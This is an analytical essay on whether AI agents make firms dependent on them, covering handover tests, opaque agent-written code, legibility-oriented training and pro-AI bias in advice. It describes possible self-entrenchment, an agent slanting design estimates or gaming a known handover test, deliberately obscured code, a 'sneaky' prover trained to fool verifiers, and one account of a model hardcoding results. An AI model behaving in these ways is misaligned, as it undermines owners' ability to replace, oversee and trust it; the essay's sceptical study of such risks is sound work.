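None of this shows an agent making itself hard to replace. A feature flag can be a short configuration file, which most programmers could maintain more easily than an account with an outside service. The projects were new and small, so a larger product may have been unnecessary. The models may also have repeated whatever was common in their training data, as Ong and Vikati point out. The study didn't measure how long another maintainer takes to change the custom parts, which would be needed to tell whether the agents built something only they could easily maintain or just kept the projects simple.

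Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a rerun by the same research group on newer models, found more custom code but also gave more reason to think it harmless. The custom share was 21.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5 on the same requests. But in 53 of its 163 custom builds, Fable named a commercial product that could replace the custom code later. It named Redis, a standard product, as the successor to all 16 of its home-made caches (temporary stores that save a program from fetching the same data twice). In one case it explained that it had kept the connection small so that Redis could take over when the system grew.

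An agent trying to entrench itself would be unlikely to leave directions for removing its work. But the notes don't prove that removal would be easy, and they cover only a third of the custom builds. Amplifying also sells private benchmarks to tool makers, who have an obvious interest in hearing that agents aren't choosing their tools.

Fable also gave a more mundane explanation. It said it had written its own login system because the standard service needed an account and keys that only a person could create. A firm that wants an agent to use standard parts may only need to open the accounts first.

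### Schedules, credentials and a project that can change agents

If the wholesaler's agent starts itself on the first of the month and logs in to the bank with credentials stored on its vendor's platform, the monthly close will stop when the firm cancels the agent, however good the documentation is. The firm can easily avoid this by controlling the schedule and logins itself and giving the agent access it can revoke.

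*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) describes a project that made this kind of change. Anderson, who works at IBM Research, built KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing groups of servers, almost entirely with AI coding agents. At first the agents kept their own schedules. They stopped without warning when they hit a usage limit or paused to ask for permission, and he would wake up to find that nothing had happened for hours. He moved the scheduling to ordinary operating-system tools. He also moved the record of who was doing what from the agents' conversations to a shared, versioned database, so that an agent starting without context could see what the last one had finished.

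Anderson made these changes for reliability, but they also made it easier to change agents. His system can run on tools from Anthropic, Google, GitHub or Block, and one command switches a worker between them. He estimates that switching models would take "modest effort", while rebuilding the surrounding tests and instructions would take months. In a shorter account published by the CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, the estimates are a weekend for the switch and three months for the rebuilding.

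These are one maintainer's estimates, and he doesn't report timing a swap. By his own figures, the project accepted 86% of all proposed changes but only 37% of those from GitHub Copilot, which suggests that the agents are less interchangeable than the software allows. Copilot may have received different tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a firm that switched agents because it takes only one command might be disappointed.

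With one human maintainer, the project merged 4,499 changes in 100 days and runs 74 automated workflows. A human team could presumably take over from the agents, because everything is in files that a person can open, but it would have to accept a much slower pace. Nobody has tried this, so how much slower the work would be is unknown.

### Easier between agents than between agents and people

Shared standards are making it easier to move from one agent to another. *The Former Monopoly of Convenience*, a newsletter article, reports that more than thirty coding agents appeared in the first half of 2026 and converged on the same conventions, including MCP, a protocol for connecting models to tools, and a common file format for describing a project to an agent. One open-source agent, OpenCode, works with models from over 75 providers. The article concludes that switching models takes almost no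 effort, because a developer can do it by editing one line of configuration.

That is true of the connection, but what passes through it is less portable. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) notes that when developers use several coding agents on one project, their preferences and the fixes each agent has learned end up scattered among separate memories. Models may also work best in the software they trained with. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer acknowledged that the company trains its Codex models specifically for the Codex software. Tursio's instructions needed rewriting even though it stayed with one maker.

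Standards still narrow the gap between the wholesaler's agent and a rival, perhaps by a lot. They do almost nothing for the bookkeeper, because she doesn't use a protocol to do the work. If every agent can read the old one's notes and no person can, the firm can choose among many vendors but can no longer close its books without AI. Competition between vendors protects the firm if it wants to leave because of a price rise, but not if a regulator or lender insists that a named employee be able to explain the accounts.

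### The handover test

A handover test measures the gap directly. An independent maintainer who has never worked on the system receives everything the firm would still own after cancelling, including the code, notes and logins, but cannot consult the agent. For the wholesaler, the maintainer would first redo the close for a past month whose correct figures the firm already has. The maintainer would then make some changes that the firm picked in advance, such as a new tax rate or a supplier that starts billing in euros. The incumbent makes the same changes from the same starting point. The maintainer's hours up to the first correct close estimate T, and the hours each of them spends on the changes give a rough idea of r and m.

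This test is hard to justify for a small system. In the example, the takeover alone takes 10 hours for design A and 60 for design B. A firm with a 20% chance of replacing its agent loses about 13 hours, on average, by having B instead of A, so a 60-hour test takes more time than it would save. Stopping after 15 hours would be enough to tell A from B, but even that is slightly too long for one close. The test makes more sense for a large system, for a random sample of a firm's systems, or for a vendor that sells the same design to hundreds of customers. The firm also recovers some of the time, because it ends up with somebody who can run the close.

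Tests that compare AI models are much cheaper to run, but someone still has to write them. Tripathi and colleagues used 110 questions from real customer workloads to check whether Tursio was ready for a new model, and found that choosing good questions took time and close knowledge of the data.

The choice of maintainer can distort the result. A rival model might pass in minutes where a bookkeeper would fail, and a second copy of the same model would show almost no gap, so the firm should test the replacement it would actually use. Averages can also mislead. Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether inheriting another model's notes reduced retained performance by more than five points, averaged over both directions. The average loss was −1.5 points, apparently a slight gain, because Qwen's large loss and Llama's large gain cancelled out.

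A test run in an ordinary month will miss work done only at year end. An agent that knows the test is coming might also write its documentation around the tasks it expects. This does little harm if the tasks vary, since the firm still gets the documentation, but a fixed list of tasks would soon stop being a useful test.

### Complex work and willing owners

A high score on the test may come from the complexity of the problem rather than the agent's design. Suppose the wholesaler has negotiated a different rebate with each of 400 suppliers, and some depend on the whole year's purchases. Any maintainer might need 60 hours to understand the rebates, no matter who built the system. The fair comparison is with the simplest design that would have done the job. If that design would take 55 hours to hand over, the agent's choices account for only five of the 60.

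The simpler design usually doesn't exist, but an agent could be required to describe it. Under a conditional permission, the agent would have to stop before building anything that it expected would take a named replacement more than, say, 20 hours to take over. It would write down the plainest alternative it could find, estimate the takeover time and running costs of both designs, and get the owner's approval. The owner would estimate how likely the agent was to be replaced, since the agent is badly placed to judge that. An auditor could check for the record and the approval, and a handover test would test the takeover estimate for the chosen design. The estimate for the unbuilt design would remain a guess, and an agent that wanted to stay could make that design look worse than it was. A second agent or an outside programmer could check the comparison in an hour or two, much less time than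 it would take to build both.

This rule doesn't depend on motive, so it would apply even to the agent that picked design B without thinking about its successor. It would also delay some good systems until someone had time to read a page of estimates.

Some owners will read the page and choose to depend on the agent. Lopopolo's team decided at the start that people would write no code. The team estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, and within five months it had roughly a million lines. The project is "optimized first for Codex's legibility", and people may review changes but don't have to. In one case the agents wrote their own version of a small public package because that was easier than working around behaviour they couldn't inspect. The gap between Codex and a human team working on this code must be large. Lopopolo admits that nobody yet knows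 whether such a system will stay coherent over years.

Calling this entrenchment would be odd, because the owners chose the arrangement for a benefit they understood. They also work for the company that makes the agent, so they have little reason to worry about its prices. A wholesaler that knew the size of the gap could reasonably make the same choice, much as an informed director or beneficiary can approve a conflict of interest.

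Approval does become outdated, however. The controller who accepted 60 hours of dependence in the first year may have left by the third, when another two years of supplier exceptions have raised it to 200. Her successor would have inherited a level of dependence that nobody approved. The firm could ask for a new estimate at each renewal, when it can still decide whether to pay for the next year.

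## Code that people cannot follow

Whoever takes over the wholesaler's close has to read the program that runs it. The 400 supplier rebates would make any such program hard to read, but an agent can also write unreadable code for an easy problem. A new maintainer can fix some unreadable code in minutes, but there is some that even a very capable reader can't understand.

### Four kinds of opacity

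Code can simply be too long. Suppose every supplier charges 20% tax, and the agent writes a separate line for each one:

```
if supplier == "Abbott": tax = 0.20
if supplier == "Baxter": tax = 0.20
if supplier == "Chandra": tax = 0.20
```

The code continues for another 397 lines like these. The firm's programmer understands each line but has to read them all to be sure that none is different. Another AI could replace them with a single line and confirm that every past invoice still gets the same tax.

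Code can also be badly structured, so that things happen where nobody would look for them:

```
def print_report(ledger):
    for row in ledger:
        row.total = row.total * 1.20
        print(row.total)
```

This function adds the tax when it prints the report, which its name doesn't indicate, so printing the report twice adds the tax twice. Another AI could move the calculation to a sensible place, but it would need good tests because other parts of the program may rely on the mistake.

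Sometimes the code is clear but the reason for it is missing:

```
if supplier == "Hartley" and month == 12:
    amount = -amount
```

This rule reverses the sign of Hartley's amounts every December. Hartley may issue its year-end credit notes with the wrong sign, or the agent may have been patching one bad invoice three years ago. Another AI can guess the reason, but it can't recover it unless the firm still has the emails or invoices behind the rule. Until someone finds out, nobody can safely delete the rule.

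Finally, an author can write code to be hard to read:

```
q = lambda z: z * (1 + int("14", 16) / 100)
```

If an agent writes a 20% tax rate as 14 in base 16, the code still adds the right tax, but a programmer who searches the file for "20" won't find the rate. Another AI could decode the line immediately and give the rate a sensible name, but it could not tell whether the agent meant to hide the rate or had copied a strange example.

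Deliberately obscure code is the most blameworthy of the four, but it would do little to protect an agent from a rival AI. The short, tidy rule about Hartley is a bigger obstacle to a rival, and an honest agent could easily have written it. Any of the four could be an obstacle to the bookkeeper or the firm's one programmer.

### Experiments with human maintainers

The most direct evidence on whether people can maintain AI-assisted code comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these programs at random and had to extend it without AI.

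| | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending unassisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of code covered by tests (median) | 70% | 70% |
| Self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in time ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on AI-assisted code, so the trial is good evidence against a very large slowdown but not against a moderate one. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Almost half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

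The trial took place in late 2024, when most of the AI users worked with GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Borg and colleagues did not see anyone hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer who reads and corrects an assistant's suggestions may produce clearer code than an agent that works alone, so the result may not apply to the wholesaler.

Understanding also depends on who wrote the code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java program themselves and produce another by prompting a model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants finished 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little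 with the task understood the code significantly less well.

These programs were only one method long, and the model was small by present standards. Still, the study suggests a difficulty that doesn't depend on how clearly an agent writes. The wholesaler's programmer would struggle at first even with good code because she wasn't there when the agent wrote it. She would have the same trouble with a contractor's code, so a fair test compares AI-assisted code with other people's code, as Borg and colleagues did.

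### Agent-written code in real projects

Studies of open-source projects can cover autonomous agents and far more code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people and followed the accepted ones for 90 days. Projects later reversed 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. None of the five agents' code needed more follow-up changes per line than human code.

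Claude Code's additions had deeper nesting, where one condition sits inside another, with a median of four levels compared with three for humans and the other agents. Its pull requests were also much larger, which may account for some of the nesting. But Claude Code's additions also had the most comments, while a typical pull request from a human, Codex or Devin had no comment lines.

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in 100 projects for at least six months. In the first month, the agent files received about half as many changes as the human files. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of all changes to agent files and 16.8% of changes to human files. The researchers acknowledge that developers may be leaving some agent files alone because they can't understand them.

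Neither study assigned tasks at random, so people may have given agents the easier ones. The code in both dates from July 2025 or earlier. Laboratory comparisons using older models are also fairly favourable to AI-written code. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found that a GPT model's solutions to programming problems had fewer bugs than human solutions and often took less effort to fix. On competition-level problems, however, some of the model's solutions had serious structural faults that the human ones did not.

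The results are worse when agents keep adding to the same program. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) gave agents 36 problems whose requirements grew in stages. Their code became more repetitive and its complexity became concentrated in fewer places, and both changes happened faster than in a sample of human-maintained projects. Telling the agents to write better code improved the first version but did not stop the decline. A study by He and colleagues of 806 GitHub projects, cited by Borg and colleagues, found that projects developed faster after adopting Cursor but their code became more complex. Sawada and colleagues give the long-term rise in complexity as 41%.

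This decline matters more to the wholesaler than the program's initial state, because the agent will add exceptions every month. The studies use different measures, so they can't show whether newer models write clearer code than older ones.

### What training rewards

Developers often improve coding models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become standard to base the reward on unit tests, which run part of a program and check the result. In the simplest version, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and its readability doesn't affect the reward.

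If clear and tangled programs pass equally often, this reward favours neither, and the model keeps whatever habits it already had. But if tangled programs pass even slightly more often, training pushes the model towards them. Suppose, with invented figures, that clear programs pass 90% of the time, and programs cluttered with extra checks and special cases pass 92% of the time. Training on tests alone then favours clutter. A developer could correct this by adding a clarity score c, from 0 to 1, with a weight w:

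reward = pass + w·c

If clear programs score 0.8 for clarity and cluttered ones 0.4, their average rewards are 0.90 + 0.8w and 0.92 + 0.4w, where w is the weight on clarity. The clear style has the higher average reward when w is above 0.05.

Rewarding clarity does not have to make programs less correct. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025), researchers added a reward based on automated measures of code quality. The model trained with it passed tests at least as often as one trained without it, and wrote shorter programs. The quality reward should carry only modest weight, though. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of such techniques, describes a case in which training for quality alone led a model to produce empty programs or bare comments, which score well because they contain nothing to criticise. The review also found that only 15 of 124 studies checked qualities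 other than the one they targeted, so a technique that makes code safer could also make it harder to read without anyone noticing.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attempt to train for legibility, using mathematics instead of code. The researchers trained a small verifier model to judge whether solutions were correct. They then trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that would fool it, and repeated the cycle. As training went on, people checking solutions under time pressure judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and the sneaky prover's work less accurately.

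The model trained to be legible solved about 60% of a set of school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the rewritten solutions got 56.9% right, compared with 22.3% for their version of the 2024 method. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

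A coding agent could work in the same way, first getting the program to run and then rewriting it for a human reader. But it is harder to check that the rewrite hasn't changed anything than it is with a school problem, where only the answers have to match. The two versions of the matching program have to agree on every invoice, including next year's. Rewriting also can't restore a reason that the agent never recorded.

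### Do the faults all lean towards needing more AI?

In *Your AI Coding Agent Is Building Job Security*, software developer David Tom Foss thinks something worse than careless training is going on. He describes an eight-hour session in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 12,800 lines of code for a program meant to make discoveries in physics. The program kept reporting the same three findings, which Opus had written into the code. Opus described one of the faults accurately in its handover notes but, instead of fixing it, asked him what to do. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, fixed the program within minutes.

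Foss argues that if these mistakes were random, AI code would sometimes be too complicated and sometimes too simple. He says the faults instead consistently lean towards complexity and towards code that only AI can maintain.

Random mistakes would not balance out, because there are far more ways to tangle a clear program than to make it clearer. Careless changes by anyone will mostly make the code worse, so code that gets harder to follow does not on its own show that an AI agent is trying to make itself indispensable.

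Complexity is also only half of what Foss needs to show. Complicated code protects an agent only if it slows down the replacement more than it slows down the agent. To test for this, one would have people and agents make the same changes to agent-written code and to human-written code, and calculate

lean = (P₁ − P₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

Here P₁ and P₀ are the effort a person needs to change agent-written and human-written code, respectively, and A₁ and A₀ are the effort an agent needs. If the result is positive, agent-written code shifts maintenance towards AI.

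The trial by Borg and colleagues bears on the first bracket. People took a median of 37 minutes less on AI-assisted code, but this difference could have been due to chance. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied the second in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They took 1,377 tasks from public coding benchmarks, removed the contents of some functions, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the versions that passed the original tests. The same model then attempted a further change, once on its own code and once on the original human code.

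The tests covered Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, the model succeeded less often on its own code. GLM's success rate fell the most, from 45.2% to 32.0%. On the same benchmark, Claude's fell from 46.3% to 38.6%, while GPT-5's hardly changed. If agents wrote code that suited themselves, they should have done better on it.

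These results are evidence against Foss's claim, but they don't refute it. Borg and colleagues measured people's time with the assistants of 2024, and Patel and colleagues measured how often later agents succeeded, so the two results can't be compared directly. The human code also came from public projects that the models may have seen in training, which could have made it easier for them. Patel and colleagues did not ask people to work on the agents' code, because recruiting enough developers would have been impractical, but that comparison would matter most to the wholesaler.

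The studies Foss cites do not supply the missing evidence. By his account, the analytics company GitClear found that duplicated code had doubled and that refactoring, the tidying of existing code, had fallen by 60%. Those findings support the claim about complexity, but duplicated code is a nuisance for every maintainer. He also cites a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that they were faster. The trial measured how long the work took, which is weak evidence of how hard the resulting code is to maintain.

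His own session is weak evidence too. It is a single case without a proper control, since Haiku started with Opus's diagnosis. A cheaper model took over the program in minutes, which suggests that Opus was easy to replace, at least with another AI from the same maker. Opus also left an accurate account of what needed fixing, just as Claude Fable left notes on replacing its custom parts. Neither fits an agent trying to stay in use. Foss counts Opus's account as part of the sabotage because he sees it as a confession that disarms criticism, but he would presumably have counted silence about the fault as sabotage as well.

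Foss says the physics program posed no threat to Opus, and concludes that the sabotage happens by default. But one would expect a habit to produce faults whether or not the agent has anything to lose. He suggests a better test, which is to compare the code an agent writes for tasks that would make the user less dependent on it with the code it writes for other tasks. Researchers would need to match the tasks for difficulty and have people grade the code without knowing which task it came from.

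Agents' code could still favor further use of AI without any agent intending it. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks has good reason to add a new function rather than edit an old one, because the edit might break a test. Over many tasks, this produces the duplication and neglected cleanup that Foss describes. Training data could have a similar effect if much of it consists of tutorials and sample programs that spell everything out. Foss also blames training on human ratings, which he thinks rewards an impressive volume of output.

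More code is a bigger problem for people than for agents. Foss estimates that a person checking code for hidden faults reads 100 to 200 lines an hour. At that rate, his 12,800 lines would take between 64 and 128 hours, whereas Haiku navigated them in minutes. If code keeps growing and people can't read any faster, the firm will depend more on AI, even if every line is harmless.

### How to measure clarity

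Automated complexity measures are the easiest option to use. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, counts the separate paths through a piece of code. An agent could follow a limit on that count, and an auditor could check it in seconds. But when Patel and colleagues looked at cases where a model succeeded on only one of the two versions, the complexity of the starting code did not help predict which version. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the program handled errors or invalid input, which complexity measures don't detect.

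An agent can also easily meet complexity limits without making code clearer. It can split one tangled function into 30 tiny ones, each with a perfect score, but the reader still has to work out how they fit together. In the first phase of Borg and colleagues' study, one participant used AI to add 10,788 lines to a system of about 2,500 lines. Most of the new lines were comments, tests and a large library, and the result had the second-highest quality score in that phase. The score is an average over files, so adding much more code to read doesn't in itself lower it.

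Timing how long a stranger takes to make a set change, as in the handover test, comes much closer to measuring what the wholesaler cares about. But people vary enormously. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 developers to detect a medium-sized difference reliably, and the wholesaler has only one developer. A vendor with hundreds of customers could run such a trial. Even then, the tester would have to vary the changes, or an agent could put the tax rate in a well-labelled settings file and leave the rest of the code hard to follow.

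A third measure compares the program with a simpler one that does the job equally well. The firm could ask a second agent for the simplest program that gives the same results for the past 12 months, then compare how long people take to read and change each one. Unlike the other two measures, this helps show whether the program is complicated because the problem is hard or because the solution is bad. But the second agent might make its version simpler by leaving out something that matters, such as a rebate that no supplier claimed that year. The first agent could also add pointless quirks to its program, such as an odd way of rounding subtotals. Any program that gave exactly the same results would have to copy those quirks, so no simpler version would count as equal.

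None of these measures reliably detects a missing reason. The Hartley rule has low complexity, a stranger could change the tax rate without noticing it, and an equivalent program would copy it. More comments won't necessarily help. Borg and colleagues found that 79% of the AI-assisted solutions added comments, compared with 54% of the others, but they note that AI-generated comments often describe the surface of the code and offer people little. A comment such as "reverse the sign in December" would be accurate but wouldn't explain why the sign is reversed.

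A narrower rule would work better here, requiring the agent to name the email, invoice or instruction that called for each exception it adds to the program. An auditor can pick 20 exceptions and look up the documents. The agent could cite an unrelated email, but anyone who opened it would see that. The bookkeeper could do this check without reading the rest of the code.

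## Advice to hand more work to AI

When the wholesaler's controller asked the agent what to automate next, it recommended credit control and supplier payments, both of which its vendor would sell her. An old email can show her why the agent added a rule about Hartley's credit notes, but nothing in the wholesaler's files shows whether the firm needs an AI agent for credit control. She therefore can't easily check advice that would bring the vendor more business.

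### Advisers who sell the remedy

Economists call what the mechanic sells a credence good. A buyer can judge clothes by looking at them and wine by drinking it, but some services leave her unsure even afterwards whether she needed them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni gave these services their own category in 1973. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists use the term in two ways. In one, the buyer can tell whether the service worked but not whether something cheaper would have worked too. In the other, she can't easily judge its quality. AI credit control could be a credence good in both senses. The controller would see customers paying, but she wouldn't know whether the reminders built into her accounting package would have been enough, or whether a tactful phone call would have kept a customer who left.

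The expert in Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, diagnoses the problem and also sells the solution. He can overtreat by selling more than the customer needs, undertreat by selling too little, or charge for work he didn't do. Theory predicts honest advice if he earns the same from either remedy:

p₁ − c₁ = p₂ − c₂

Here p₁ and c₁ are the price and cost of the small repair, and p₂ and c₂ are those of the large one. Competition can lead experts to set such prices, but only if customers are fairly similar, it is impractical to get the diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another, and the customer can see which repair she got. If she can't see it, honest treatment is still possible when the expert is liable for any fault that remains. He can then charge one price for fixing the car, and has no reason to do more than the cheapest repair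 that works.

Suppose the wholesaler's vendor charges £1,200 a year for AI credit control that costs £400 to provide. The vendor earns £800 if the controller accepts the advice and nothing if she switches on the reminders she already owns. A flat fee for unlimited use would reverse the incentive, since each new task would add computing costs but no revenue. To be neutral, the vendor would have to charge its costs plus the same margin whatever the agent recommended. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, call equal mark-ups appealing in theory but impossible to implement across all treatments.

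Unlike a mechanic, who knows what he earns from a gearbox, an agent may have no information about its vendor's margins. Neutral prices would remove the vendor's reason to slant the advice, but a model that had acquired a bias toward AI in training would still recommend it.

### One patient and 180 dentists

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often experts recommend a remedy that the customer doesn't need. They sent one patient, with the same x-ray each time, to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had decay confined to the enamel, which should not be filled, according to Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the researchers. Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended fillings anyway, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. Each of them proposed between one and six fillings, and together they proposed filling at least 13 different teeth.

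The dentists disagreed so much about which teeth to fill that some were probably just mistaken. But dentists with free time were more likely to overtreat. Each extra day's wait for an appointment was associated with a drop of more than one percentage point in the chance of an unnecessary recommendation. This fits a sales motive, although worse dentists may also have fewer bookings. The practice's price level made no significant difference. Gottschalk and colleagues explain this by saying that a dentist with an empty chair gains from any profitable filling, however small the profit. A software vendor with spare computing power likewise gains from any profitable extra use.

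On some visits, the patient mentioned that he had sent his x-ray to an online service and expected a second diagnosis, but this did not significantly change the rate of overtreatment. In studies by Currie and colleagues in China, however, the prescription rate fell from 64% to 39% when patients with flu-like symptoms showed that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics. A fact about antibiotics applies to every patient with flu, but somebody has to read each x-ray individually. Similarly, the controller could learn from published tests that AI reads invoices well, but not whether it should chase her slowest payer, who is also her biggest customer.

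### What models say about AI

An equivalent experiment would ask many agents to advise a firm that needed no more AI, but the available experiments are less direct. Trabelsi and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 requests for five recommendations each, such as the best investment sectors at present. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. It appeared in 41% of the investment lists and in nearly all of those about what to study or what company to start. Trabelsi and colleagues don't count this as bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, and asking for the "top" options "right now" may make models more likely to include it.

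Their other two experiments compared the models' salary estimates with official figures. One used American records of 2,004 jobs, half with AI-related titles, matched on occupation, industry, state and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. In the other experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues swapped the titles in 495 matched pairs, leaving the other details alone. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, whereas the recorded pay for AI jobs was only 2.7% higher.

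The swap shows that the title caused the higher estimates, but it is less clear that those estimates were wrong. The records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for the occupation and area, rather than what the employer paid. If employers pay AI specialists more than the standard rate, a model could be right about actual salaries and still appear biased.

The remaining experiment avoids this problem because it used counts of degrees and other credentials awarded by colleges. Relative to the real numbers, the models' estimates were 28.5% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes (95% interval 12.8% to 46.3%). The difference fell to 14.6% when the models had the previous year's figure. All 11 models gave relatively higher estimates for AI programmes in both comparisons. A model that overestimates AI's growth could well overestimate what AI would do for a wholesaler,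 but none of these questions involved choosing between an AI system and a person for a particular job.

### Telling bias from good advice

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) told models to bet $100 on either a human expert or an algorithm. They showed the models ten past predictions from each, along with the actual outcomes, on tasks that included diagnosing heart disease and predicting students' results. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the researchers varied which one was better.

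This design separates bias from poor judgement, because an adviser that is merely inaccurate makes mistakes in both directions. One can measure the slant as

slant = E(AI) − E(human)

where E(AI) is how often the adviser picks the machine when the person is better, and E(human) is how often it picks the person when the machine is better. The table gives both error rates for a typical task, calculated from the regression coefficients that Bo and colleagues report.

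| Models tested | Picked the algorithm when the human was better | Picked the human when the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 69% | 22% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 32% | 3% |
| Smaller models, January 2026 | 7% | 2% |
| Larger models, January 2026 | 4% | under 1% |

The 2024 models strongly favoured algorithms. When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the remaining slant was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.06). When asked directly, the older models had rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, and an "LLM agent" as even less trustworthy than a plain "algorithm". The newer models gave the two similar average scores but rated the algorithm higher more often than not. An agent's general opinions about AI are therefore a poor guide to what it will recommend when shown a track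 record. The controller would get better advice by giving the agent last year's collection figures than by asking whether AI is good at credit control.

Other evidence suggests that models prefer human sources. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026), four models were more willing to adopt an answer when it was attributed to human experts than when it was attributed to other AI models, even if the answer was wrong. Models therefore don't always prefer AI, and an auditor has to test for that preference in the kind of advice the firm will use.

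An auditor can test whether an agent favors AI services by changing only the label on an option. The auditor describes a credit-control service by its price, error rate and contract terms, and calls it an AI agent in half the trials and an outside bookkeeping team in the rest. If the agent recommends the service more often under the AI label, the label is influencing the advice. The test takes little time, and the auditor doesn't need to know which service is better. But a preference for one label isn't always a mistake, because a short description can't cover every difference between software and people. An agent could also pass the test and still give bad advice because it wrongly believed that the AI service had a lower error rate.

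Detecting that sort of mistake requires a benchmark of which tasks AI does better. Published benchmarks go out of date as models improve, and their test cases may not resemble the wholesaler's customers. The firm could make its own by randomly dividing 100 similar overdue invoices between the bookkeeper and the agent, then counting how many each collects within a month.

### When the advice makes itself true

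The firm would have to run that comparison before it handed the work over. Suppose the bookkeeper collects 85% of overdue invoices within a month and the agent would collect 80%, so the advice to hand over credit control is wrong. If the firm follows it anyway and the bookkeeper's rate falls by five points for each year without practice, she would collect only 75% after two years. An auditor who tested both at that point would find the agent better and conclude that the advice had been good. The replacement-cost gap would have grown because the bookkeeper got worse, even if the agent had built nothing that only it could maintain.

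The figures above are invented, but doctors may lose skill in this way. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

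People may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The wholesaler's next programmer might therefore never learn enough to judge the agent's work, even though she uses it every day.

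Losing a skill can be worthwhile, and few accountants regret no longer adding up columns by hand. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational delegation from preference inversion. In rational delegation, a person hands over work because the AI has an advantage, and she either could still do it herself or knows what she has given up. Delegation counts as preference inversion only if the person prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task alone to the required standard, and denies or discounts the loss.

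Margondai and colleagues describe their model as theoretical and propose a way to test it. They predict that a person's unaided performance will hold up at first, then drop sharply once they have delegated enough. A gradual decline would count against the model. Researchers would have to follow individuals, because people reach the drop at different times, so the group average would decline gradually even if each person's performance dropped sharply.

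The wholesaler can check the second condition by having the bookkeeper do the work unaided once a year. The third is harder to check, because it depends on what she believes. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74 of 290 young American chatbot users agreed that they were dependent on AI, and that participants described their abilities fading. Both findings are people's own impressions rather than measurements of skill. Users who notice the loss don't meet the third condition, however dependent they are.

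Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but worry that people may not have time to relearn it when they need it. The bookkeeper could probably get back to 85% within a few months, but not in the week that the vendor's service fails. Margondai and colleagues suggest having people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found in an experiment that measures of this kind reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions, though users liked them less. Nobody has shown that such measures prevent skills from fading over years.

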